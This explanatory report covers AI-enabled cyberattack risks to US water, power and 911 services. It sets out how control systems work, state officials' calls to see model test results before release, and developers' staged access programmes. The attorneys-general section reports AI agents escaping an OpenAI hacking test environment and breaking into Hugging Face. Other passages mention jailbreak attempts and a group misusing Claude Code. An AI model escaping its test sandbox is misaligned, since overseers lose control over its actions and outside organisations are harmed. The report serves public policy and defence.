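# AI-enabled cyberattacks on water, power and emergency services, and the states' case for seeing test results before release

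## How water, power and emergency services are run and protected

Critical services are those whose failure quickly endangers the public, such as drinking water, electricity and emergency response. In the United States, much of the work of running or protecting them falls to state agencies, counties, cities, public authorities and publicly owned utilities (together, state and local bodies). These services all depend on computers, some for office work such as sending out water bills and others to open valves, start pumps and trip circuit breakers. An attacker who takes control of a computer that runs equipment can do physical harm from another continent. AI models that can find and use flaws in software have made such attacks a more pressing concern, and people now disagree about who should know what a new model can do before its developer releases it.

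### From the river to the tap

Engineers call the computers that control physical equipment operational technology (OT). A short checklist from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Assessing if a Water & Wastewater System has Operational Technology* (2024), lists the places where a water system may use OT: source intake, treatment, storage, distribution, pumps and monitoring. An imaginary town of 3,000 people, with one river intake, one treatment plant and one water tower, could use it in all of them.

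Pumps at the river lift raw water to the plant. The town's operator there adds a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together, lets the clumps settle, filters the water and disinfects it, usually with chlorine. Larger pumps push the clean water up to the tower, and gravity carries it from there through the mains to the taps. Sensors along the way measure the flow, the cloudiness of the water, the chlorine left in it, the pressure in the pipes and the level in the tower.

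The measurements go to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the standard federal handbook from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a loop. A sensor sends a measurement to the controller, which compares it with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to a valve, breaker, switch or motor. If the tower's set points are four and six metres, the PLC starts a pump when the water falls to four metres and stops it at six, with nobody present. Chlorine dosing can work the same way, in which case anyone who can change the set points can change how much chlorine goes into the water.

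The operator follows all this on a screen, the human-machine interface, which displays levels and alarms and lets the operator change set points. The tower may be miles from the plant, so a control box at the tower, called a remote terminal unit, reports by radio, telephone line or cellular modem. The central computer, links and field devices together are called SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. In one NIST example, the control centre collects readings from the field at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. An attacker can change commands and alarm thresholds, and can send the operator false readings to hide those changes. NIST lists both as possible incidents.

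Remote connections let an operator on call check an alarm from home, and let the contractor who installed the controls repair them without a long drive. Many small and rural utilities outsource such work, as an official of WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, acknowledged in CWEA's *WaterISAC’s Cybersecurity Fundamentals for Water and Wastewater Utilities*. Darby (2026), Tennessee's chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that some local governments relied on part-time or shared staff to manage critical systems. Attackers can also use each remote connection to get in. TAUD's *Cybersecurity Advisory*, a notice from the Tennessee utility association, says the most exposed points include unprotected control devices on cellular links and the devices that read lift stations, the small pumping stations that raise sewage to a higher pipe.

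The town hall also uses computers for email and billing. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, Hinchman (2026) says much of the sector's growing exposure comes from links between such business systems, the internet and control equipment that used to be isolated. Cutting every link would help, though EPA warns that even an "air-gapped" system, one with no internet connection, may still be vulnerable. For example, a contractor's memory stick can carry malware into it.

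### How control equipment differs from office computers

An office computer lasts three to five years, while control equipment usually lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, according to NIST. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes equipment that lasts for decades. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main federal adviser to operators of critical services, wrote it with four other federal departments and agencies. A controller that a town bought in 2008 may have years of service left, and its designers may well have assumed that no stranger would ever reach the network.

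Because of that assumption, many control devices carry out a command without checking who sent it. CISA writes that most OT networks operate without authentication (proof of the sender's identity) or encryption. An intruder with access to such a network and some knowledge of the plant can stop a pump by sending the PLC the same "stop" message that the operator's screen sends. The intruder doesn't need to find a software flaw to do this.

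Secure versions of the industrial protocols, the languages in which these devices exchange messages, have existed for more than two decades, according to CISA guidance that MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported in February 2026. CISA interviewed owners and operators to learn why so few use them. It found that the obstacles were cost, complexity and operational risk rather than a lack of technical solutions, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). The operational risk is real, since encryption can delay a time-critical message and an expired digital certificate can halt a working process.

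Software flaws also take longer to fix in these systems than in an office. An office can install a patch, which is a software update that removes a flaw, overnight and restart its machines in the morning, but restarting a controller may stop whatever it runs. NIST notes that owners must often plan outages days or weeks ahead, and that both the vendor and the user need to test an update first. It adds that some control systems run on operating systems that the vendor no longer patches. CISA discourages patching outside planned maintenance windows unless the danger is unusually great. In the meantime, it recommends isolating the vulnerable machine, restricting the paths to it and watching it more closely. A water plant that learns of a flaw early may therefore be able to take these precautions the same day, but it will often have to wait to install the patch.

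Office security exists largely to keep data secret and intact. In a plant, safety comes first and continuous operation close behind, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. For example, a login screen that locks after three wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts department but could be dangerous in a control room during an emergency.

### The power grid and the 911 centre

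Power systems use the same kinds of parts at greater scale and speed. A distributed control system, which coordinates many controllers on one site, runs the power station, while SCADA systems monitor and switch the lines and substations outside. Protective relays open a breaker when they detect a fault, and they are usually programmed to do so without an order from the control centre.

The town's water tower holds a reserve, so residents still have water for a while after the pumps stop. Grid operators have far less slack, because generation has to match demand from moment to moment. The grid is also connected across state lines, so failures can spread. In an example from NIST, a failed communications link leaves operators unable to see the state of the grid, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads until whole regions lose power, including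 their water treatment plants. Most water systems are not connected to one another. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), written for Congress after reports of attacks in at least seven states, notes that a disruption would therefore stay within one community, although some systems serve millions of people.

An emergency call centre receives and passes on information. When someone dials 911, a call taker sees the caller's number and approximate location and types the details into dispatch software. A dispatcher then sends police, firefighters or an ambulance by radio, and the crew may read the details on a terminal in the vehicle. Warren Sponholtz, Florida's chief information officer, told the same House subcommittee about a rural sheriff's office that wanted money to secure such terminals, which deputies use to reach dispatch and police records.

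Apart from their radio equipment, emergency call centres run mostly on the same operating systems, databases and network links as ordinary offices. They are therefore exposed to ransomware, the most common criminal attack on offices, which locks an organization's files until the victim pays. Such an attack can delay an ambulance without touching any industrial controllers. Dispatchers can fall back on paper maps and voice radio, and a neighbouring centre can take the calls if the two have arranged it beforehand, but both options are slower. A call centre can often patch its computers faster than a water plant can, but it can tolerate almost no interruption while doing so.

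### Who owns and oversees the services

A public water system is one that serves the public, and its owner may be a city, a special district or a private company. The federal definition, given in EPA's *Information about Public Water Systems*, covers any system that has at least 15 connections or supplies an average of at least 25 people on at least 60 days a year, so a campground or a school with its own well can qualify. Official totals vary, probably because some of the data are older. Hinchman gives more than 153,000 drinking water systems, plus 16,500 wastewater systems, while EPA's page gives more than 148,000 drinking water systems and the Congressional Research Service gives nearly 144,000.

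For attacks on households the more useful figure is the number of community water systems, those that supply the same homes all year. The Congressional Research Service counts nearly 49,500 of them, serving more than 324 million people, very unevenly:

| Community water systems | Share of systems | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Serving 3,300 people or fewer | 81% | 7% |
| Serving 10,000 people or more | under 10% | 84% |

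About 40,000 systems are therefore roughly the size of the imaginary town or smaller. An attacker who wants to harm many people would look to a few thousand larger utilities, but one who wants an easy success has many more targets to choose from.

Federal law, chiefly the Safe Drinking Water Act, leaves most day-to-day supervision to the states, which check that each system meets state and EPA standards. The law requires fairly little on computer security. Community systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", prepare an emergency plan, and certify to EPA every five years that they have done so. Smaller systems may do the same. In March 2023 EPA told states to examine the security of control equipment during their regular inspections. Opponents challenged the instruction in court, arguing that EPA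 had exceeded its authority, and EPA withdrew it that October. The agency has since told GAO that existing law significantly limits its power to close the gaps.

Electricity has fewer owners and stricter rules than water. NAWC (2026), the association of private water companies, puts the number of electric utilities at 3,300. About 2,000 of these are public power utilities, most of them small and owned by a city or district. Investor-owned companies serve the majority of customers, and cooperatives supply much of the countryside. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry standards body, writes security standards for the interconnected network, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees them. The standards largely exclude local distribution lines, which state commissions, city councils or cooperative boards supervise. Several water associations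 now want a standards body modeled on NERC for their sector.

Counties, cities and sheriffs' offices run most of the country's several thousand 911 centres, often with money from state telephone fees. The Federal Communications Commission regulates the telephone companies that deliver the calls, but no federal agency holds the centres to a common security standard like those NERC enforces on the grid.

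### Who protects them

A water operator who sees a pump behaving strangely at night will probably call the contractor first. Several public and nonprofit bodies also offer help, but what they offer depends heavily on the state.

State security offices set policy and buy protection in bulk. New York created the post of Director of Security and Intelligence in February 2026 to put cyber defence, intelligence and work against foreign influence under one official. Florida's state technology office buys security tools for local governments, which saves small towns the work of purchasing and much of the cost. Tennessee protects its counties and towns, though it has no legal duty to, because it considers a weakness in one place a risk to the whole state. Darby reported that federal grants had paid for protection on 89,684 local government computers and other devices.

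State operations centres watch for cyberattacks. New York's Joint Security Operations Center works around the clock with 65 analysts and carried out more than 16,000 investigations in 2025, according to Colin Ahern, who holds the new director's post and testified alongside Darby. A separate state team helps local governments after a break-in. It responded to 145 incidents in 2025 and 157 in the first months of 2026. Ahern attributes the rise partly to a new law requiring local bodies to report incidents within 72 hours. Florida's centre also sends people to the site to help with recovery.

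Ahern compared two counties to show the value of such services. Responders cleared an intruder in 37 minutes in the county that had the state's monitoring software, but took two days in the county that lacked it. Two incidents cannot establish a general rule, and this kind of monitoring is of limited use for water and power because it runs on ordinary computers. CISA notes that it is difficult to install on anything below the operator's screen or the engineer's workstation, so a state centre may see an intruder cross the town's office network but be unable to follow them once they reach the PLCs.

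Each governor can call up the National Guard, a part-time military force with trained cyber units. *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity*, from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, describes how these units assist state and local governments after attacks. In New York, some Guard members work full-time in the operations centre.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, connects the states. It gives members warnings about current threats, help during incidents and discounted security tools. It can also spot the same attack in several states at once, which no single state can do. It has lost its federal funding.

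CISA monitors threats nationally and has intelligence on foreign governments. It issues public advisories, examines utilities' systems for weaknesses at no charge, and helps with serious incidents. It is not required to help water utilities, nor are they required to accept its help. CISA has lost about a third of its staff over the past year.

### Flaws, exploits and the testing of AI models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker can use, such as an unchanged factory password or a programming error that lets a specially formed message crash a controller. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and building a reliable exploit for it are separate tasks, and each has traditionally taken skill and time.

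Defenders have relied on that time. Ideally, the vendor learns of a flaw first and distributes a patch before anyone has an exploit. If attackers exploit the flaw first, it is called a zero-day, because the vendor has had no days to prepare. Ahern, citing IBM, told Congress that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working exploit had fallen from weeks to hours. Darby said that monthly patching is no longer enough. Both were asking for federal money, and neither gave measurements for pumps, relays or other control equipment.

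They attribute the change largely to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models can read and write computer code, so they can help programmers find errors before release and help attackers find them afterwards. Darby said Anthropic's Mythos was the first model in which officials had noticed the new level of ability.

Pre-deployment testing means measuring what a model can do, including hacking, before its developer releases it. Testers may give the model a program with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes an exploit, or place it in a simulated network and record how far it gets. The results may show which kinds of system the model can attack, how reliably, and with how much human help. Operators could use the results to decide what to disconnect or repair first, but some of the same information could help an attacker choose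 a target.

Ahern asked Congress for two things. The first is testing visibility, which means developers would share their test findings with federal, state and local bodies early enough for them to prepare. The second is early defensive access, which would let state operations centres use the models to look for weaknesses in their own systems at the same time as federal agencies and large technology companies. A state could have either without the other. At present the developer learns the results first, and a limited circle of companies and federal bodies may learn some of them before release. One of those bodies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the federal government. The dispute is over who else should learn what a new model can do, and how long before its public release.

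## Why state officials want to see test results before release

State security officials expect to deal with the damage if attackers use a new model against a water plant or a 911 centre, so they want to know what the model can do while there is still time to act. Colin Ahern of New York and Darby of Tennessee made this case to a House subcommittee on 21 May 2026, six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Between them, they argued that state and local bodies protect critical services but cannot prepare, because new models shorten the time between finding a flaw and using it, and these bodies hear about new abilities late. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

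### The argument step by step

Ahern told the subcommittee that state and local systems provide "more direct services to more Americans" than the federal systems for which officials are now planning AI defences. He said nobody would expect a local portmaster to fight off a foreign warship, yet towns face foreign governments' hackers largely alone. His argument is hard to dispute for a city waterworks or a county 911 centre, but it is weaker for electricity, where engineers at investor-owned companies would often have to act on a warning.

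The claim about speed is based largely on Mythos. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99 percent of them were still unpatched on 7 April. House members repeated those figures in a letter to the National Cyber Director, the president's chief adviser on cyber policy (Office of Rep. Bob Latta, 2026). Until a flaw is patched, anyone with an equally capable model may find it too.

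Ahern concluded from this that more groups would be able to carry out the most sophisticated cyberattacks. Until then, only a few well-funded governments and their contractors could do so, and diplomatic and legal pressure restrained them to some degree. Criminals and terrorists with the same abilities would feel less of that pressure, so defenders would have to block their attacks or recover from them quickly. He expected the time, effort and skill needed for such attacks to fall steeply within six months, a period that ended in late November.

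Reports from the autumn fit the direction of Ahern's forecast. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) covered new research on attacks against these services. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that experts were advising state and local governments to treat outages as a "new normal" because of the increase in discovered flaws. But Ahern predicted more successful attacks by small groups, and these do not necessarily follow from more discoveries.

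A state official who first heard the details of Anthropic's Mythos model at a May briefing started weeks behind the technology companies chosen for early access, but still a little ahead of the public. *States brace for AI-driven cyber attacks* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic first shared the model with more than three dozen of these companies to give them a head start. The May briefings drew more than 100 senior public-sector technology officials. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. WaterISAC's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* told utilities that this model made much of the Mythos capability broadly available, although Anthropic diverts certain sensitive requests to another model.

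The broad release came about two months after the preview. An office that patches monthly could install two rounds of updates in that time, while a water plant that restarts its controllers only during planned outages might install none. Darby testified that this interval "continues to shrink", which leaves vendors little time to write and distribute patches. She gave no dates, and one pair of releases cannot establish a trend. She also went further than Ahern, warning that even a state with preview access would struggle because government security teams might have to do work that vendors used to do. Neither witness asked Congress to lengthen the interval.

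A state would not usually have to rely on a company's briefing, because the federal government coordinates between technology vendors and utilities. But in April it was in open conflict with Anthropic and had spent a year cutting CISA, as Axios reported in *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Ahern said CISA and the Department of Homeland Security now gave New York less threat intelligence, of lower quality, and fewer classified briefings. On 7 May Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer wrote to the department, which had ended MS-ISAC's funding the previous September, and MeriTalk reported his complaint that there "could not be a worse time" to undercut the centre.

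The weakest step in the states' argument is the last one, that hearing late leaves officials unable to prepare. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* reports that 47 percent of state security chiefs surveyed by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) and the consulting firm Deloitte lacked confidence that they could fend off AI-enabled attacks. But they may lack confidence for reasons that no test result would fix. "We are under-resourced, and that's part of what is causing us fear," Alan Fuller, Utah's chief information officer, told Jenkins. Fuller also cited an expert estimate that hackers would obtain frontier models within six to nine months, which gave states some warning but was far too vague to help a county decide what to fix.

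### Four separate requests

The states' wishes amount to four requests, though public discussion tends to treat them as a single demand for "access". A developer or a legislature could grant any one of the four without the others.

| Request | What a state would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Findings on what a new model can attack, how reliably, and with how much human help | Before release |
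| Early defensive access | Use of the model to look for weaknesses in the state's own systems | Before release |
| A say in testing | A chance to propose which equipment and attacks the testers try | Before testing begins |
| Misuse reports | Notice that someone has used a model against critical services | After the developer detects it |

#### Test results

Ahern wants a federal law to require large developers to share their results with "federal, state, and local stakeholders". He did not say who counts as a stakeholder, how many days ahead the results should arrive, or how detailed they should be.

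Detailed test results would help states more than general ones. Warren Sponholtz of Florida told the same hearing that a generic alert about a vulnerability is not enough. Agencies need to know what attackers are exploiting, where it is likely to matter, which systems may be exposed, what to do and how urgently. Suppose testers find that a new model can reliably break into one brand of cellular modem that small water systems use. A state office could ask every utility with that modem to take it offline before the release. If the testers report only that the model completed seven of ten simulated intrusions, up from four, the office learns that the danger has grown but not which equipment to take offline.

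Official results might cover what the House members' letter requests from federal evaluators: the types of flaw a model can reliably discover or exploit, the cost of each useful exploit, and how well the safeguards against misuse work. These measurements would describe the size of the danger better than its location. In April, WaterISAC told utilities in *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that Mythos changed the speed and scale of existing threats but was not a completely new class of attack. If that is right, utilities already know many of the proper precautions, and general results would mainly give them a reason to act sooner. That could still help a manager who has money for either a new pump or a safer remote connection, and who might choose differently after seeing a measured danger and a release date.

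States might also get what they need without seeing any results themselves, if CISA studied the results, or used the model, and told operators what to repair. In *AI cybersecurity leaders stress the need for US leadership* (2026), published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the subcommittee's chair said that CISA's success in turning early model access into practical guidance would be a "central oversight question". The case for sending results directly to states is therefore strongest while CISA is short of staff. It would be weaker if Congress rebuilt the agency, which Ahern also wants.

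#### Early defensive access

Ahern's phrase "two-tiered defense" describes unequal access to the models. Federal agencies and a few large companies are beginning to get frontier AI for defence, while state and local defenders have few established ways to obtain it. His request covered both state operations centres and fusion centres, where agencies pool intelligence.

He cited the House members' letter in support and said it had 32 signers, though the copy from Rep. Bob Latta's office has 35 signatures. The letter supports his case only in part, because the signers call for wider "controlled defensive access" but would give priority to engineers at major technology companies who build browsers, phones, operating systems and networking products. They don't name state governments among the recipients.

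But early access has won more visible support than the other requests. In June President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local governments get cybersecurity tools. The same month Anthropic offered states $100,000 in credits through a defence programme with room for 100 members (GovTech, *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos*, 2026). In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many other companies signed an open letter urging AI labs to give hospitals and infrastructure providers their best models (The Irish Times, *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing*, 2026).

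A bill followed in September, as Starks (2026) described in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed that CISA run a trial programme giving operators of critical infrastructure free use of frontier models and technical help. It would favour nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small organizations. The bill would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Gottheimer was concerned that many communities cannot afford to use the models, which developers charge for by the token, a small unit of text. Free access alone would not give a utility a head start, because if it received a model on the day of public release, attackers could get it at the same time.

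Access to the model would help only if the recipient could fix the flaws the model finds, and the states' premises alone do not establish this. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, asked in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026), "When they get it, where do they start?" If the flaw is inside a controller, a state team would usually still have to wait for the manufacturer to patch it.

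#### A say in testing

On 4 May 2026, 14 states sent AI companies a joint letter. Ahern, whose state led the effort, said the states wanted the companies to take better account of state, local and critical infrastructure interests when they develop and deploy their models. Axios reported that senior security officials from the states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, urgently asking to join projects that test the cyber capabilities of new models.

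Joining such a project could mean helping to choose the targets or simply using the model on one's own network. Schumer was similarly ambiguous in his letter three days later, when he asked how the Department of Homeland Security would give state and local governments access to secure testing and evaluation environments.

The fact that states hear late justifies giving them a say in testing only if testers working without them overlook equipment that matters to states. Ahern's testimony offers no evidence that testers do this, but the choice of what to test affects how useful the results are to states. If nobody tests a model against PLCs or emergency dispatch software, the results will contain little that a water operator or a 911 director can use, however early they arrive.

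#### Misuse reports

Ahern also wants developers to report when they detect someone using their models in cyber operations against critical infrastructure. This request needs the fewest assumptions, because a state that protects a water system has an interest in learning that someone is attacking such systems, whether the model used is new or two years old. The developer would not have to disclose what an unreleased model can do.

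Such a report might cover an incident like one from September 2025. According to Jenkins, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and governments. Anthropic published an account of the incident. New York already uses reports of local break-ins similarly. When a town reports a compromised account, the state can find related accounts on its own systems, take precautions and share the technical signs of the attack with others.

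Ahern proposed a separate duty to report catastrophic events, modelled on New York's AI law. It would cover any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that left the imaginary town of 3,000 without water for a week would probably fall below that threshold, so the duty to report misuse is far more relevant to small utilities. Neither report would help anyone prepare for a model that attackers have not yet used.

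Darby's testimony supports Ahern's account of the problem, but she did not ask for test results. Her recommendations include immediate notice of emerging threats and zero-day vulnerabilities, guidance on securing new technologies, and emergency money that states could get in days instead of months.

### What the attorneys general want

State attorneys general joined the debate as law enforcers. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

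In August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records and to halt internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced exploitation until it showed it could run them safely (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*).

A larger group wrote to the leaders of Congress in September. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The count in the headline of *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (ABC News, 2026) leaves out New York, whose attorney general, Letitia James, led the coalition. At least one signer was a Republican, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily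 Intel, 2026).

The coalition made five demands:

- federal oversight of safety testing, with expert leadership and consistent benchmarks
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
- leaders who can make safety decisions without pressure to maximize profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no federal override of state AI laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce federal protections

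The attorneys general of 38 states signed at least one of the two letters, and Oklahoma's signed both. The signatures are good evidence of concern in both parties but weak evidence of support for Ahern's proposal. Public findings after an incident would serve some of the same purposes as misuse reports, and federal oversight would probably produce more test results. But none of the five demands would give state and local bodies those results before a release.

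The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to supervise the tests themselves, but it is barely relevant to whether a water utility could use the findings. The Republican attorneys general's demand is also hard to reconcile with Ahern's plan, because a developer has no new results to share while its tests are on hold. Both sides could accept tests run in an environment that an outside body had first checked for security.

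### What the operators have asked for

The people who run the services have said less about test results than the state officials who speak for them. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) wrote to congressional leaders on 5 August after attacks on several water systems. It asked for money, training, better information-sharing between agencies, and rules that allow for the great differences among utilities. It also backed travelling technicians for rural systems and a renewal of the law that protects companies when they share information about threats. None of its listed requests concerns AI test results. Its chief executive, David LaFrance, did say that success depends partly on "timely threat intelligence" (AWWA, 2026), which could perhaps include early test results.

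Public power utilities have shown more interest in AI models, but they too have focused on repairs. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global (2026) that patches and other protective measures must now come as fast as the models find flaws. He also said federal officials had encouraged utility executives and AI developers to talk before the new models came out, so some parts of the power industry may have had an informal warning that a small water system did not.

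Emergency-call associations do not appear to have asked for test results either. StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, reported that nearly 90 percent of call centres surveyed had suffered at least one outage in the previous year because of old equipment or cyberattacks. The emergency technology firm Carbyne conducted the survey with help from the National Emergency Number Association, whose chief executive, Brian Fontes, responded by calling for investment.

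This difference may have something to do with who could understand the results. A state operations centre has analysts who can turn a technical finding into instructions. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security told Axios that in some small communities, the person in charge of computers might be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson. That person would need to be told which device to unplug and by what day. Even state technology chiefs count money and small jurisdictions among their main worries, along with the risks of connecting critical infrastructure to the internet, according to StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026).

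In May, four people familiar with the discussions told Nextgov/FCW that OT providers and their industry groups were frustrated at being left out of the first round of Mythos access and were privately asking to join. They wanted to use the model, which is different from seeing its test results. One of the four said the people who decided on initial access had not been thinking about OT. American Water, one of the country's largest regulated water companies, had met the National Cyber Director's office to discuss Mythos and AI threats in general.

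## Why AI developers give early access to a chosen few

When a new model is good at finding software flaws, Anthropic and OpenAI both give it first to organizations they have vetted, especially those whose repairs protect many other people. If they released it to everyone at once, criminals could start looking for flaws on the same day as the engineers who have to fix them. Withholding the model would leave engineers without its help, and the flaws would still be there when another company built a similar one.

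Anthropic made this case in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April. The company wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would use them less carefully. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

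Two days later Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI, testified to a House subcommittee. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) said that letting defenders use the new abilities first is one of the most effective responses. He also warned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, copying its abilities without its safeguards.

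Meserole thought nobody should have been surprised by Mythos. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best models would score 87 percent on a well-known programming test a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80 percent, and Mythos scored 93 percent. If progress is that regular, a state could anticipate roughly how capable the next model will be without seeing its test results.

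### Why large software makers came first

Project Glasswing began with 11 outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits to use the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, the free code that many products share. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. The flaw, which the maintainers have patched, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

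The argument for starting with such organizations is that one fix from them can protect many others. Suppose 5,000 water plants run their operators' screens on the same operating system, and the system has a serious flaw. Its maker can write one patch for all of them. If each plant received the model instead, most would have nobody to run it, and the few that found the flaw would have to report it to the same maker and wait for a patch. Anthropic estimated in June that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No American water utility serves close to that many, so choosing partners by this measure favours the companies that utilities buy from.

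Some of the partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). But Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching what the models found, and in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced the danger enough.

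The argument from reach is weaker for control equipment. A controller's maker may no longer support it, so no patch will come. The program a contractor wrote for one treatment plant may exist nowhere else, so no large vendor will ever check it. Attackers can also compare software before and after a patch to work out what the flaw was, so a plant that must wait months for an outage to install the patch may be in more danger after its release than before.

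When Dragos, a security firm that specializes in control systems, joined Glasswing, it noted that developers had built and tested most AI flaw-finding tools on office-type systems, while flaws in OT carry different risks and the equipment stays in service much longer. Dragos sells OT protection, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difference, but NIST's handbook also describes long service lives and slow repairs.

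Starting with large software makers therefore makes sense for the ordinary software in a 911 centre or a utility's office, but it does much less to protect an old PLC at a pumping station. Meserole himself named small operators in water, energy, health care and local government as particularly exposed. He said skilled attackers may once have thought these operators not worth the effort, but automation is likely to change that. Under a rule based on reach, they would also be the last to get early access.

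### From restricted preview to public release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for about 50 organizations |
| 2 June | It adds about 150 more, including some in power and water |
| 9 June | It releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | It suspends both models after a federal export-control order |
| Late June | The government lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again |
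| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring general access to Fable 5 |

The first partners had access to the model at least nine weeks before its public release, and many had been using it for several weeks before the April announcement. The power and water companies that joined on 2 June got access seven days before the release.

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. A utility manager who read this would not have expected Anthropic to judge its safeguards strong enough just a week later, as it did in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The two statements can be reconciled, since the first concerned safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Anthropic admitted that Fable's would also catch some harmless requests.

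The public got Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as the partners' Mythos 5, but separate AI systems screen requests to Fable and pass those about cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as though it had no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the people using them.

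The defenders' head start therefore extends beyond 9 June, until attackers get past the safeguards or another developer releases an equally capable model without them. Anthropic estimated on 2 June that many rivals would have such models during a period that began this month and runs to June 2027.

State officials could also read some test results during the preview. In April, Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, which described the model's abilities and safety tests. The public could therefore learn roughly how capable the model was two months before Anthropic released a similar one, though only Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview. The examples in the April announcement came from widely used software, not industrial controllers.

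The federal government interrupted this plan in June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) explains that the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, and that Anthropic blocked everyone to be sure of complying. Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that selected organizations got Mythos back first, and Fortune (2026) reports that Fable returned worldwide a few days later. The order was meant to protect national security, but it also left defenders without Mythos 5 for about two weeks.

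Both developers objected to this kind of control. Anthropic asked for a process set by statute. OpenAI had just received permission for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, but complained that case-by-case approval "keeps the best tools" from cyber defenders, among others (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Control-system firms had made much the same complaint about Anthropic's choice of partners in May.

### How an organization gets access

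OpenAI admitted more people from the start. In April it began expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). The programme, which OpenAI describes as based on identity and trust, checks users' identities, and their level of access determines what the model will do for them.

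Anthropic moved closer to this approach on 6 October, when it opened Mythos-class models to applicants through three levels of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing members move to the highest level.

| Level | Intended users | Permitted work | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, most operators of critical infrastructure, individual researchers | Responding to incidents, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
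| Red Team | Teams that attack systems with the owner's permission | Simulated attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
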